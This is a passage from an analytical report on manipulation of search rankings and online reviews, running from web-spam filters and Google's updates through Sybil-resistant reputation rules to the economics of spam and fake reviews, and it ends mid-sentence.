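In a 2007 competition to identify web spam, filters of the kind used for email did as well as link-based methods. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) measured how useful such a filter is to the person searching in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*.

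Cormack and colleagues used material from TREC, a series of tests in which research groups run the same searches on the same collection of pages. The 2009 collection contained a billion web pages, about half in English, and the results were much worse than expected. When the team inspected the top-ten results from two of their own search methods on the full English collection, 81% of the pages from one and 63% from the other were spam. They counted junk pages as spam whatever the author intended, so they did not have to guess at motives.

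The filter was very simple. It broke each page into overlapping strings of four characters and learned a weight for each string, without using links or even separating the words. An ordinary PC scored all 500 million English pages in about 48 hours.

Cormack and colleagues trained three versions of their spam filter, each on a different set of examples. The first set came from an older collection of British sites, and the second was 756 pages they labelled in 2 hours and 20 minutes. For the third, they ran 1,000 popular searches, starting with "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results for each as spam without looking at them. This worked fairly well because spammers target popular searches so heavily. Combining all three filters worked best.

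In the 37 sets of results that research groups had submitted for the full English collection, an average of 2.5 of the top ten pages were relevant. After Cormack and colleagues removed the 70% of pages that the combined filter rated most like spam, the average rose to about 4.2, estimated from their published figures. Their own simplest search method was the worst of the 37 before filtering, with fewer than one relevant page in ten. After filtering, it did better than the best unfiltered method. How well a method did before filtering had almost no relation to how well it did afterwards. For these searches, removing spam mattered more than the choice of search method.

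Filtering made one set of results slightly worse. That set was drawn entirely from Wikipedia, so it contained no spam, and the filter removed some good pages.

This is strong evidence that filtering can improve a ranking when spammers have never encountered the filter. The pages dated from early 2009, so they couldn't change in response. A filter built on character strings is also vulnerable to the added-word attacks that beat email filters.

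### Panda, Penguin and clicks

In February 2011 Google released Panda, an update aimed at "content farms", which published huge numbers of thin articles to match popular searches. Google said the update noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. To build it, Google asked outside raters questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, then looked for measurable features that separated the sites they liked from those they didn't. Like TrustRank, Panda extended human judgments to other sites, but it used shared features instead of links.

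Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted bought links and keyword stuffing. Google estimated that it affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Penguin demoted sites that had spammy links pointing to them. Owners don't control who links to their sites, so a competitor could try to get a site demoted by buying spammy links to it. In October 2012, Google gave owners a tool for disowning links. In 2016, it changed Penguin to ignore spammy links instead of demoting the whole site.

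Ignoring bad links causes fewer false positives, but it also means that a spammer who fails loses only the money he spent. Google still warns that when it neutralises spammy links, the site permanently loses any benefit they gave (guidance quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, 2026).

Publishers have less control over what searchers do. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google in 2023 about Navboost, a system that uses about 13 months of clicks to help rank pages. A publisher can write a tempting title but can't easily stop disappointed readers from returning to the results and clicking on something else. Faking that behaviour takes many visitors who look like separate people with ordinary habits.

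Clicks resemble the user reports that help email filters, but they are a weaker measure of quality. A reader who clicks on a headphone review and leaves satisfied may never learn that the reviewer hadn't touched the headphones. Pages at the top of the results also get more clicks because of their position, and new pages have no click history. Clicks are scarce for rare searches, which a good deal of spam targets, commonly by putting up pages for thousands of unusual searches that each have little competition.

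### Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputations

In March 2024 Google added three practices to its spam policies. *Scaled content abuse* means mass-producing pages mainly to gain rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. *Expired domain abuse* means buying a lapsed domain to exploit the reputation its previous owner built. *Site reputation abuse* covers hosted third-party material, such as a newspaper section rented to a company that publishes discount codes. That April, Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, a figure outsiders can't check.

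The rules on expired domains and borrowed reputations are a response to the weakness in TrustRank, which is that people will buy or rent a reputation if it is hard to fake one.

Publishers objected to Google's rule on site reputation. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers for carrying commercial partners' material, which the Commission regarded as a common and legitimate way to earn money. Google replied that the policy protects searchers from sites that sell their ranking.

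This is a dispute about false positives, and the two sides disagree about what counts as an honest item. A page of discount codes can be useful and still owe its ranking to the newspaper's reputation. To order pages by usefulness, a search engine should adjust for that reputation without penalising the page. Google now does something fairly close to this in the European Economic Area, where it ranks such pages separately but does not apply the manual penalty.

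### A year of product searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best outside evidence on how these contests develop over time. It examines product reviews, where the incentive to manipulate rankings is unusually clear. Many review pages carry affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something, so a highly ranked site can collect commissions without testing any products.

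Bevendorff and colleagues turned product categories from two public lists into 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this on 24 August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October 2022 to 19 September 2023, a period that included eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking. In total, they collected 6.6 million results.

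For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that nobody has a reason to optimise pages for. It ranks pages from a fixed 2022 collection by a simple formula based on words. They also sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories by hand, including "spam" (product lists with no real editorial content) and "review farms" (sites that mass-produce low-effort reviews alongside some editorial content).

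| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 4 of 45 | 14 of 62 | 19 of 62 | 1 of 30 |
| Review farms among the most frequent sites | 7 of 45 | 9 of 62 | 9 of 62 | 3 of 30 |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole 2022 collection had affiliate links, but most pages in the collection weren't reviews, so ChatNoir's 18% is the fairer comparison. On Google and Bing, pages in higher positions also had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links was −0.99, but it was calculated from averages over thousands of pages at each of 20 positions, so it is no use for predicting where a particular page will rank.

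Bevendorff and colleagues set out three possibilities in advance: spam could rise over the year if the search engines were losing, fall if they were winning, or come and go as search engines and spammers took turns adjusting. They concluded that the third was the most likely.

Outright spam sites on Google were usually short-lived and often disappeared within two weeks of an update. Review farms lasted longer, though many vanished temporarily after an update. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised Google results fell after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but rose slowly between them. On Bing, the same measure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam itself or had benefited from Google's updates putting spam sites out of business.

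Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the year, and less than its rivals' throughout. But the vocabulary of the result pages became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, which they took as a sign that the quality of the writing hadn't improved.

That last inference is shaky. Bevendorff and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because long texts reuse words, and the higher-ranked pages were also longer. Nor did they test whether readers who followed the recommendations would end up with a decent product. Affiliate links and repetitive wording are only proxies for low quality, and excellent review sites use affiliate links too. However, they also cite a user study of medical websites that supports the connection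 between optimisation and poor quality, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages.

The design has other limits. It covers English searches in one very commercial genre for about a year. The first collection came just before two of Google's largest updates and the next came two months later, so the biggest change falls in a gap in the data. There was no version of Google without the updates to compare against, so some sites may have disappeared for unrelated reasons. The comparison with ChatNoir is also hard to interpret, because ChatNoir may return less spam partly by being worse at finding reviews.

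One incidental finding bears on the European dispute. When the two lead authors independently classified the most frequent sites, they agreed 76% of the time. In seven cases one classified the site as a magazine and the other as a review farm, and in five they disagreed over whether it was a review farm or spam. If two researchers with time to look can't agree on where the boundary lies, an automatic system will make decisions that some honest publisher disputes. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the most frequent sites, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a respected publication is profitable.

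On the whole, this is evidence for limited containment. Google's updates seem to keep the worst affiliate spam from taking over, though Bevendorff and colleagues had no agreed bound to test this against. Spam grew back between updates, which counts against settling. They found no sign of tracking, but they couldn't have confirmed it without measuring quality directly.

### Spam updates in 2026

Google says its automatic systems constantly look for spam, and it announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to them. It announced three in 2024 and one in 2025. The September 2026 update was the fourth that year, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google's New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026).

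Google's March 2026 spam update took 19 and a half hours to reach all of its search results, the fastest on record according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). June's took just over two days and August's a little under three. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* that the September update began on the 24th and took 13 days and 16 hours. Google called it a normal spam update and didn't explain why it took longer. A rollout's length doesn't measure its effect, and Google declined to tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the September update had changed.

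Four updates in under ten months are further evidence that web search hasn't settled. They may mean that spam is getting worse, perhaps because language models have made pages so easy to write, or that Google is releasing improvements faster. The updates are also only part of Google's response. The June one didn't target link spam or site reputation abuse, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026).

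A site that drops after a spam update may wait months to recover, because Google's systems take time to detect that it now follows the rules. The delay keeps a manipulator from quickly testing which changes are enough to recover. It is equally harmful to the owner of an honest site that the update demoted by mistake.

Google has also made rankings harder to observe. In September 2025 it stopped supporting a setting that let automated tools fetch 100 results at once, so tracking the top 100 positions now takes about ten requests instead of one. A search engine could also show altered results to visitors it suspects of tracking rankings. Manipulators would then learn less from their tests, but so would outside researchers who collect results with automated tools, as Bevendorff and colleagues did.

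## Ratings, reviews and fake identities, 2002 to today

Rating sites have the same problem that PageRank had with link farms, but with fake people instead of fake pages. A restaurant's average rating is useful only if the ratings come from many different diners, but the site can observe only accounts, which may not each belong to a different diner.

### One person, many accounts

In 2002 the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, named the practice of posing as many people at once. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman, given the pseudonym Sybil, who was said to have many personalities. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store each other's files. Keeping copies of a file on five machines doesn't protect it if one person secretly runs all five.

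Without a trusted agency to certify identities, a participant can test a newcomer directly or accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. Douceur showed that both methods fail under realistic conditions.

A direct test requires each account to do something that one person couldn't do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. But if the test is easy enough for someone with an old laptop, an attacker with a hundred times as much computing power can pass as a hundred people. Even that limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and create as many accounts as he likes. Review sites test people one at a time as they sign up, so a puzzle or a phone check makes each fake account harder to create but doesn't limit the number.

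Vouching has a similar weakness. If three existing members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

Douceur concluded that a large network needs a central authority to establish identities. A review site has one, since its operator can demand a passport or proof of purchase. But each demand also drives away honest reviewers, who gain little from posting.

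### Why treating every account alike fails

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that if an operator lets fake accounts in, no symmetric rule for calculating reputations can make them useless. A symmetric rule calculates scores only from who trusts whom, so if two accounts swapped names and all their links, they would swap scores too.

The proof starts with Mallory's account ranked below Alice's. Mallory creates a fake copy of every account in the network, including Alice's, and gives the fakes the same trust links among themselves as the originals have. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give Alice and her copy the same score. One of Mallory's accounts therefore ties with Alice. The argument fails only for symmetric rules that never rank any account above another.

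Attackers seldom need to copy a whole network. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, states a stronger version of the theorem, in which the impossibility holds even if the attacker may add only one extra account. PageRank is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it, and link farms are a practical example.

The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust outward from an account the operator knows to be honest, as TrustRank did with its hand-checked sites. Loiseau describes two such rules. One treats trust links as pipes of fixed width, and an account's reputation is the largest flow that can reach it from the trusted account. Mallory's fake accounts can't widen the pipes leading to him, so they don't raise his score. He can still improve his rank by cutting off the flow that some other accounts receive through him.

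PathRank closes this gap by ranking each account on the length of its shortest chain of trust from the trusted account. Everyone ranked above Mallory has a shorter chain than he does, so their shortest chains can't run through him, and he can't affect them by changing his own links. However, PathRank ignores every chain except the shortest, so someone with one good connection ranks as high as someone with fifty equally good ones.

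*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, adapted the flow idea to sites where users vote on news stories or videos. If each friendship link can carry only one vote to a trusted collector, an attacker whom twenty honest users have befriended gets at most twenty votes through, even with 20,000 accounts. But a collector with ten friends could then gather only ten votes in total. Their system, SumUp, therefore lets links near the collector carry more votes and keeps distant links at one vote each. This works because an attacker with few honest friends is probably far from the collector.

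In tests on friendship networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp limited the attacker to about one vote for each honest friend they had, and still collected over 90% of honest votes. Tran and colleagues also ran it on voting records from Digg, then a popular news site, where it flagged hundreds of stories that Digg had marked as popular as suspicious. They checked a sample by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of an attack.

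SumUp contains manipulation within a stated bound, but the bound depends on the number of friendships, so it is only as good as the assumption that honest people don't befriend fakes. The bound is also probabilistic, because an attacker who happens to be close to the collector gets more votes counted, at least until the collector reports enough bad votes for SumUp to narrow the attacker's links.

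### An influence that raters have to earn

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami published in 2007, doesn't need a friendship network. It relies instead on the person receiving the recommendations, because she eventually finds out whether she liked the item. They summarise the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

The operator first chooses n, the number of fake accounts an attacker might have, and c, the total damage the operator will accept from them. Damage is the increase in prediction error, summed over all items. Each new account starts with a balance of c/n. Whenever an account's rating changes a prediction, the operator waits for the recipient to rate the item, then adds any reduction in error to the account's balance or subtracts any increase. On each new item, the operator limits how far the account can change the prediction,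 so that the worst possible damage is no more than the account's current balance.

Here are three rounds of a simplified version. Predictions run from 0 (the recipient, Tess, will hate it) to 1 (she'll love it), and the error is the squared difference from her own rating. The operator sets c = 1 and n = 10, so a new rater called Rob starts with a balance of 0.1. His balance is also the weight on his opinion, so at 0.1 the prediction moves a tenth of the way to where his rating would put it at full weight. Because the error is always between 0 and 1, his rating can't raise it by more than this weight, so his balance can't fall below zero.

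| Round | Rob's balance | Prediction before | Full effect of Rob's rating | Prediction after | Tess's rating | Change in error | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.550 | 1 | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.512 | 0 | −0.098 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.397 | 0 | +0.117 | 0.129 |

Rob is honest and right in the first two rounds, and his influence grows. In the third, somebody pays him to praise a bad film. Without the limiter, he would have pushed the prediction from 0.20 to 1, and the error would have risen by 0.96. With the limiter, the error rises by 0.117 and he loses almost half his balance. Over the three rounds, Tess's predictions are still slightly better than they would have been without him.

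An account that lies from the start can do at most 0.1 of damage before its balance runs out, so ten such accounts can do at most 1 in total, the equivalent of one completely wrong prediction. An attacker who wants more influence must first earn it by improving other predictions. This limit holds however few honest raters there are. Resnick and Sami also show that a rater who wants the most influence does best by rating honestly.

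This protection has two substantial gaps. First, the limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating, but a false rating can also mislead the system about later ones. Resnick and Sami considered this a serious threat, because an attacker who knows the recommendation formula can easily predict those effects. Second, the bound covers only *net* damage. Someone could gain influence by rating a hundred well-known films accurately, then use it to promote the one film he is selling. Tess would suffer no net damage by the limiter's measure, but the seller would still have promoted his film. SumUp avoids this by using only negative feedback, so that nobody can gain influence by voting correctly on things they don't care about.

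### The price in honest information

The limiter also holds back honest newcomers. If Rob's ratings had counted in full from the start, the first two rounds would have reduced the error by 0.61. They actually reduced it by 0.146, so more than three quarters of the benefit was lost.

Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that this loss, summed over everything an honest person rates, grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c, where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the limit on the damage they can do. In 2008 they proved that no other method can do fundamentally better. Any system that keeps the damage below c must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(n/c) from every honest person.

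This is because fake accounts can build perfect records by luck. If they rate films by tossing a coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so an attacker with a thousand accounts can expect about one perfect record after ten films. With a million accounts, he can expect about one after twenty. An operator who fears a million fakes therefore can't give much weight to a record of ten correct ratings, even when it belongs to a film critic. The number of ratings a newcomer must provide before the operator can trust her grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

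Because logarithms grow slowly, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of ten raises log(n/c) only sixfold when c = 1. But log(n/c) has no upper limit, and if the attacker can create unlimited accounts, the operator has to ignore everybody. The limiter therefore has to be combined with something that keeps n finite, such as a charge for each account.

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) has a bound of a different kind, for systems that predict a user's tastes from the ratings of others. If manipulators produce a fraction r of all the data, and the user has already rated k products, then for a broad family of methods

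distortion ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − r))

where distortion measures how far the manipulators have changed the predictions. For a user with ten ratings, the bound is 0.02 if a fifth of the data is fake and 0.23 if nine tenths is. It shrinks as she rates more products, because her own ratings show which of the other raters' data resembles her tastes. This holds even when manipulators coordinate. But it goes to infinity as r approaches 1, which agrees with Resnick and Sami's result that nothing useful survives an unlimited supply of fakes. It also gives no protection to someone who has rated nothing, and that describes most people reading restaurant reviews.

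Newer designs still lose some accuracy in exchange for resisting manipulation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes giving each author the lowest of several scores instead of their average, so that inflating one score doesn't help. In simulations, fake networks and floods of machine-written papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but rank also agreed less closely with quality for honest accounts. These results come from synthetic data, and nobody has built the system.

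Commercial sites rarely offer guarantees of this kind. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, complained that most sites protect themselves by keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high stakes or using side information to spot malicious users. He compared this to the state of cryptography before it had a theory.

### Could fake reviews make ratings better?

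*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) showed that manipulation can make ratings more informative, contrary to the assumption so far in this report that it damages the signal. This happens when better sellers post more fake praise than worse ones, because the fakes widen the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings. If worse sellers post more, ratings become less informative.

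Suppose two restaurants deserve 4.0 and 3.5 stars, and each one's average rating has a normal random error with a standard deviation of half a star. The worse restaurant then has the higher average 24% of the time.

| Stars added by fake reviews | Gap between the restaurants | Chance that the worse one ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 24% |
| Better adds 0.6, worse adds 0.2 | 0.9 | 10% |
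| Better adds 0.2, worse adds 0.6 | 0.1 | 44% |

Dellarocas also showed that the helpful case arises when the seller's profit, after paying for the fakes, is *supermodular* in quality and manipulation, meaning that a little more manipulation is worth more to a good seller than to a bad one. This is plausible because a fake review that brings a diner to a good restaurant may win a regular customer, whereas a bad restaurant sells one meal. But a bad restaurant also has more room to rise, and a good one already has customers to praise it. If those effects are stronger, profit is submodular and manipulation does harm. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) modelled competing firms that post disguised praise and found an equilibrium of this harmful kind, in which firms spend more on promoting inferior products.

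Manipulation is wasteful even when it helps readers. Dellarocas found that, in many settings where honest reviews are fairly precise, every firm would be better off if nobody could manipulate reviews. Each firm does it anyway, because readers expect inflated reviews and would mark down a firm that didn't inflate its own. This contest has settled, but with firms spending money on manipulation that they would all rather save. A filter that makes faking more expensive reduces the waste, and as the amount of honest content grows, the firms themselves gain most from such a filter.

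### Who actually buys fake reviews

Dellarocas's condition leads to a testable prediction, but testing it requires a way to find fake reviews and a measure of quality that the fakes haven't contaminated, both of which are hard to get.

The most direct test used book reviews on Amazon and Barnes & Noble. In *Fraud detection in online consumer reviews*, Hu, Liu and Sambamurthy (2010) found that manipulation seemed to decrease as a product's true quality increased, the opposite of what the optimistic case requires. They also found that consumers only partly corrected for the manipulation. However, they inferred manipulation from patterns in the reviews and used the average rating as one of their measures of quality.

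Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, detected fakes more neatly by comparing TripAdvisor's and Expedia's reviews of about 2,900 hotels in American cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through it, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor. If a hotel's reviews differ between the sites because the guests differ, the difference shouldn't depend on who owns the hotel or what is next door.

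Small independent owners have more to gain from fake praise than large chains, which risk damaging their whole brand if caught. Hotels with small independent owners had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Neighbouring hotels had relatively more one- and two-star reviews, apparently because the small owners were writing them. The estimated effect was about seven extra positive reviews for the independent hotels and six extra negative reviews for their neighbours, when hotels averaged 120 reviews each.

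This is good evidence that fake reviews follow incentives, and that requiring a purchase reduces them. It is weaker evidence about Dellarocas's condition, because an independent hotel isn't necessarily worse than a chain. The fake negative reviews also complicate his argument, because he modelled firms praising themselves, but a bad hotel can also narrow the gap with a good neighbour by posting fake negative reviews of it.

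In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied more than 316,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants around Boston, including the roughly 16% that Yelp's filter had judged suspicious and moved out of the main listing. A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious praise when its reputation was weak, either because it had few reviews or because it had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants had less suspicious praise. Restaurants received more suspicious criticism when they faced new competition from similar restaurants.

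So manipulation rises when reputation is weak, which again goes against the optimistic case. But some restaurants with few reviews are good and new, and one that fakes its first ten reviews may be helping diners find it. The study also depends on Yelp's filter to identify fake reviews, and the filter could be more likely to flag reviews of little-known restaurants. Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews, and the pattern was broadly the same.

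For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, so they didn't have to guess which products had fake reviews. They recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The reviewer typically bought the product, left five stars and got the money back from the seller. This looked like a real purchase to Amazon, so a rule like Expedia's would have made fake reviews more expensive without stopping them.

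Ratings, review counts and sales all rose while a seller was buying fake reviews. Using a short period when Amazon deleted unusually many reviews, He and colleagues showed that the fake ones caused at least part of the increase in sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that customers were mostly getting poor products. Some sellers of well-rated products also bought reviews, so poor quality doesn't fully explain who buys them. Part of the fall in ratings may also come from disappointment, since a customer who expected a 4.8-star product will probably be angrier about a mediocre one.

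Amazon deleted many of the bought reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average. By then the seller had made the sales. A site can therefore end up with an accurate rating after misleading nearly everyone who used it, and any measure of containment based only on the final listing would miss this.

None of these studies is conclusive alone, and they cover only a few markets at particular times. But they use different methods to find fakes, and the three that have evidence on quality or reputation suggest that weaker sellers fake more. On this evidence, Dellarocas's optimistic case is possible but not typical, and operators shouldn't count on manipulation to improve their ratings.

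### Removals, machine-written reviews and the law

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Google says it blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews that broke its policies that year, up from 170 million in 2023. Neither figure shows how many fake reviews readers saw. If Amazon blocked 275 million fakes, about 14 million got through if it caught 95% of them, and about 69 million if it caught 80%. The number removed could also rise either because the filter improved or because people submitted more fakes.

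The text of a review has become a poor way to identify fakes. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. People were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better. Because researchers generated the fake reviews, the result doesn't show how common such reviews are on real sites.

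Operators can still use what they know about an account, such as its purchases, its age and who else reviews the same products. The influence limiter does not use a review's wording, so fluent text gives an attacker no advantage against it. Language models could still weaken it by making it easier to run many plausible accounts. The operator would then have to plan for a larger n and would lose more information from honest reviewers.

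Governments have tried to deter fake reviews by punishing the businesses that buy them. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and explicitly covers machine-written reviews. A court can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. In December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

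The rule doesn't generally make a site liable merely for hosting other people's fake reviews. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act goes further. Since April 2025, it has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. Google and Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings in 2025, after investigations that began under older law. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that it catches using fake reviews, and Amazon agreed to act against sellers who attach a good product's reviews to a different one.

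A warning on a business's profile gives it more reason not to buy fake reviews than deletion does. If the reviews are only deleted, a business that gets caught loses just what it paid, as with ignored links in web search, whereas a warning also makes its profile look worse than if it had never bought any.

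## What attack and defence cost, 2008 to today

Since 2008, researchers have checked parts of the objection that manipulators can outspend the operator on any single item. They did so by infiltrating the networks that send spam and buying from the shops that spam advertises.

### The break-even rule

An attack pays when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is what the attempt costs. Being able to spend weeks on a single page is no advantage if the page can't earn back weeks of wages. So an operator can stop an attack without recognising every fake, provided it lowers p or V, or raises C, far enough to reverse the inequality. Filters work on p.

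### What a million spam messages earn

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured p from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one owner's control). Storm's master servers sent orders through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The team ran eight of those intermediate machines and rewrote the orders so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's site. Storm would have sent the messages anyway. The copy counted each visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale, without taking card details, so a few of these sales might have failed at a real shop.

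Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports that the team tracked 347,590,389 pharmacy messages in 26 days, which produced 10,522 visits and 28 sales. That is one visit for every 33,000 messages and one sale for every 12.4 million. The average purchase was close to $100, so a million messages brought in about $8.

The spammer probably kept only half of that, about $4 per million messages, because most spammers work on commission for an affiliate programme, a business that runs the online shop, takes the payments and ships the goods. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost just under $80 at the time. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to make sense, and that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. Their main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

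With an income this small, the effect of a better filter depends heavily on the cost of sending. Suppose a new filter halves the messages that get through, and so halves sales.

| Cost of sending a million messages | Profit before | Profit after delivery halves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | $1 |
| $2 | $2 | $0 |
| $3 | $1 | −$1 |

The sender in the bottom row gives up. The sender in the top row still makes money on every message, but now has to send three million to earn what one million used to earn. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of spam people send, as long as sending it remains profitable. Kanich and colleagues noted that filters had pushed spammers to send more.

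They also warned against applying their conversion rate elsewhere, and it rests on only 28 sales, a count that chance alone could have put anywhere from about 19 to 40. Other campaigns must have done better, because a market for hired spam survived. By 2012 spammers charged $20 to $50 per million messages, according to the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year*. At those prices, a customer earning a $50 commission needs a sale for every 1 to 2.5 million messages to break even, at least five times Storm's rate.

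Still, with margins like these, raising C directly could deter spammers, but only if they had to pay the charge themselves. CircleID (2008) considered charging a hundredth of a cent per email. An ordinary person could send 10,000 messages for a dollar, but a million would cost $100, over ten times what a million of Storm's pharmacy messages brought in. However, most spam came from hijacked computers, whose owners would get the bill.

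### The bank as a bottleneck

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for costs that spammers couldn't pass on. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, identified the affiliate programme behind each shop selling drugs, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders.

One of the orders began with a Viagra advertisement from a botnet called Grum. The link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later. Shutting down any one of these services would interrupt sales, but how long the interruption lasted would depend on how easily the spammer could replace it.

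| What the seller needs | Cost or time to replace it in 2010 and 2011 |
|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| 1,000 hijacked computers | $5 to $10 in Asia, about $200 in Western countries |
| Web host that ignores complaints | From $30 a month |
| Bank account that accepts card payments | Days or weeks |

Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Few of the thousands of banks that exist will knowingly take on such a business, and the researchers couldn't find a payment company that would set up an account in under five days. They kept ordering for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks. Only one bank was not on the original list, and three pharmacy programmes, including two of the largest, moved to it.

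Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) welcomed the finding but doubted that closing the merchant accounts would end spam. Spammers had recovered from big setbacks before, and much of their mail didn't sell anything directly, such as phishing, which needs no merchant account.

### What happened when payments stopped

From late 2010, card networks and the owners of well-known brands set up a complaints procedure. A brand's investigator orders a counterfeit product, sees which bank receives the payment, and reports the bank to Visa or Mastercard, which can fine it. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period by placing their own orders. They also had a record of which merchant accounts the complaints had named.

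An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues then looked at what happened to their next order with the same programme, and did the same for accounts that had closed without a complaint.

| Next order after an account closed | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
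| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

So a complaint usually made a programme change banks but seldom put it out of business. The last row combines trades with different results. Among software sellers, no further order succeeded in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Among pharmacies, the share of such cases was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. The table is weak evidence by itself because the numbers are small and the brand owners chose their targets.

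The stronger evidence comes from the sellers. One large software company complained about every programme selling its products, and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software). But at least two had survived by dropping that company's products and still selling everyone else's. The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough.

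Changing banks was also expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who loses the account may lose that money. McCoy and colleagues put the loss at over $1 million in many cases. An investigator's purchase cost a few tens of dollars, so the attacker bore the greater expense here.

The sellers adapted by trying to recognise investigators. Some telephoned new customers, and others asked for a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. Genuine customers objected too, so the sellers now had the problem with false positives that operators usually have. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Some pharmacies disguised their transactions as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category code rose from about 10% in 2010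 to close to 70% by 2012.

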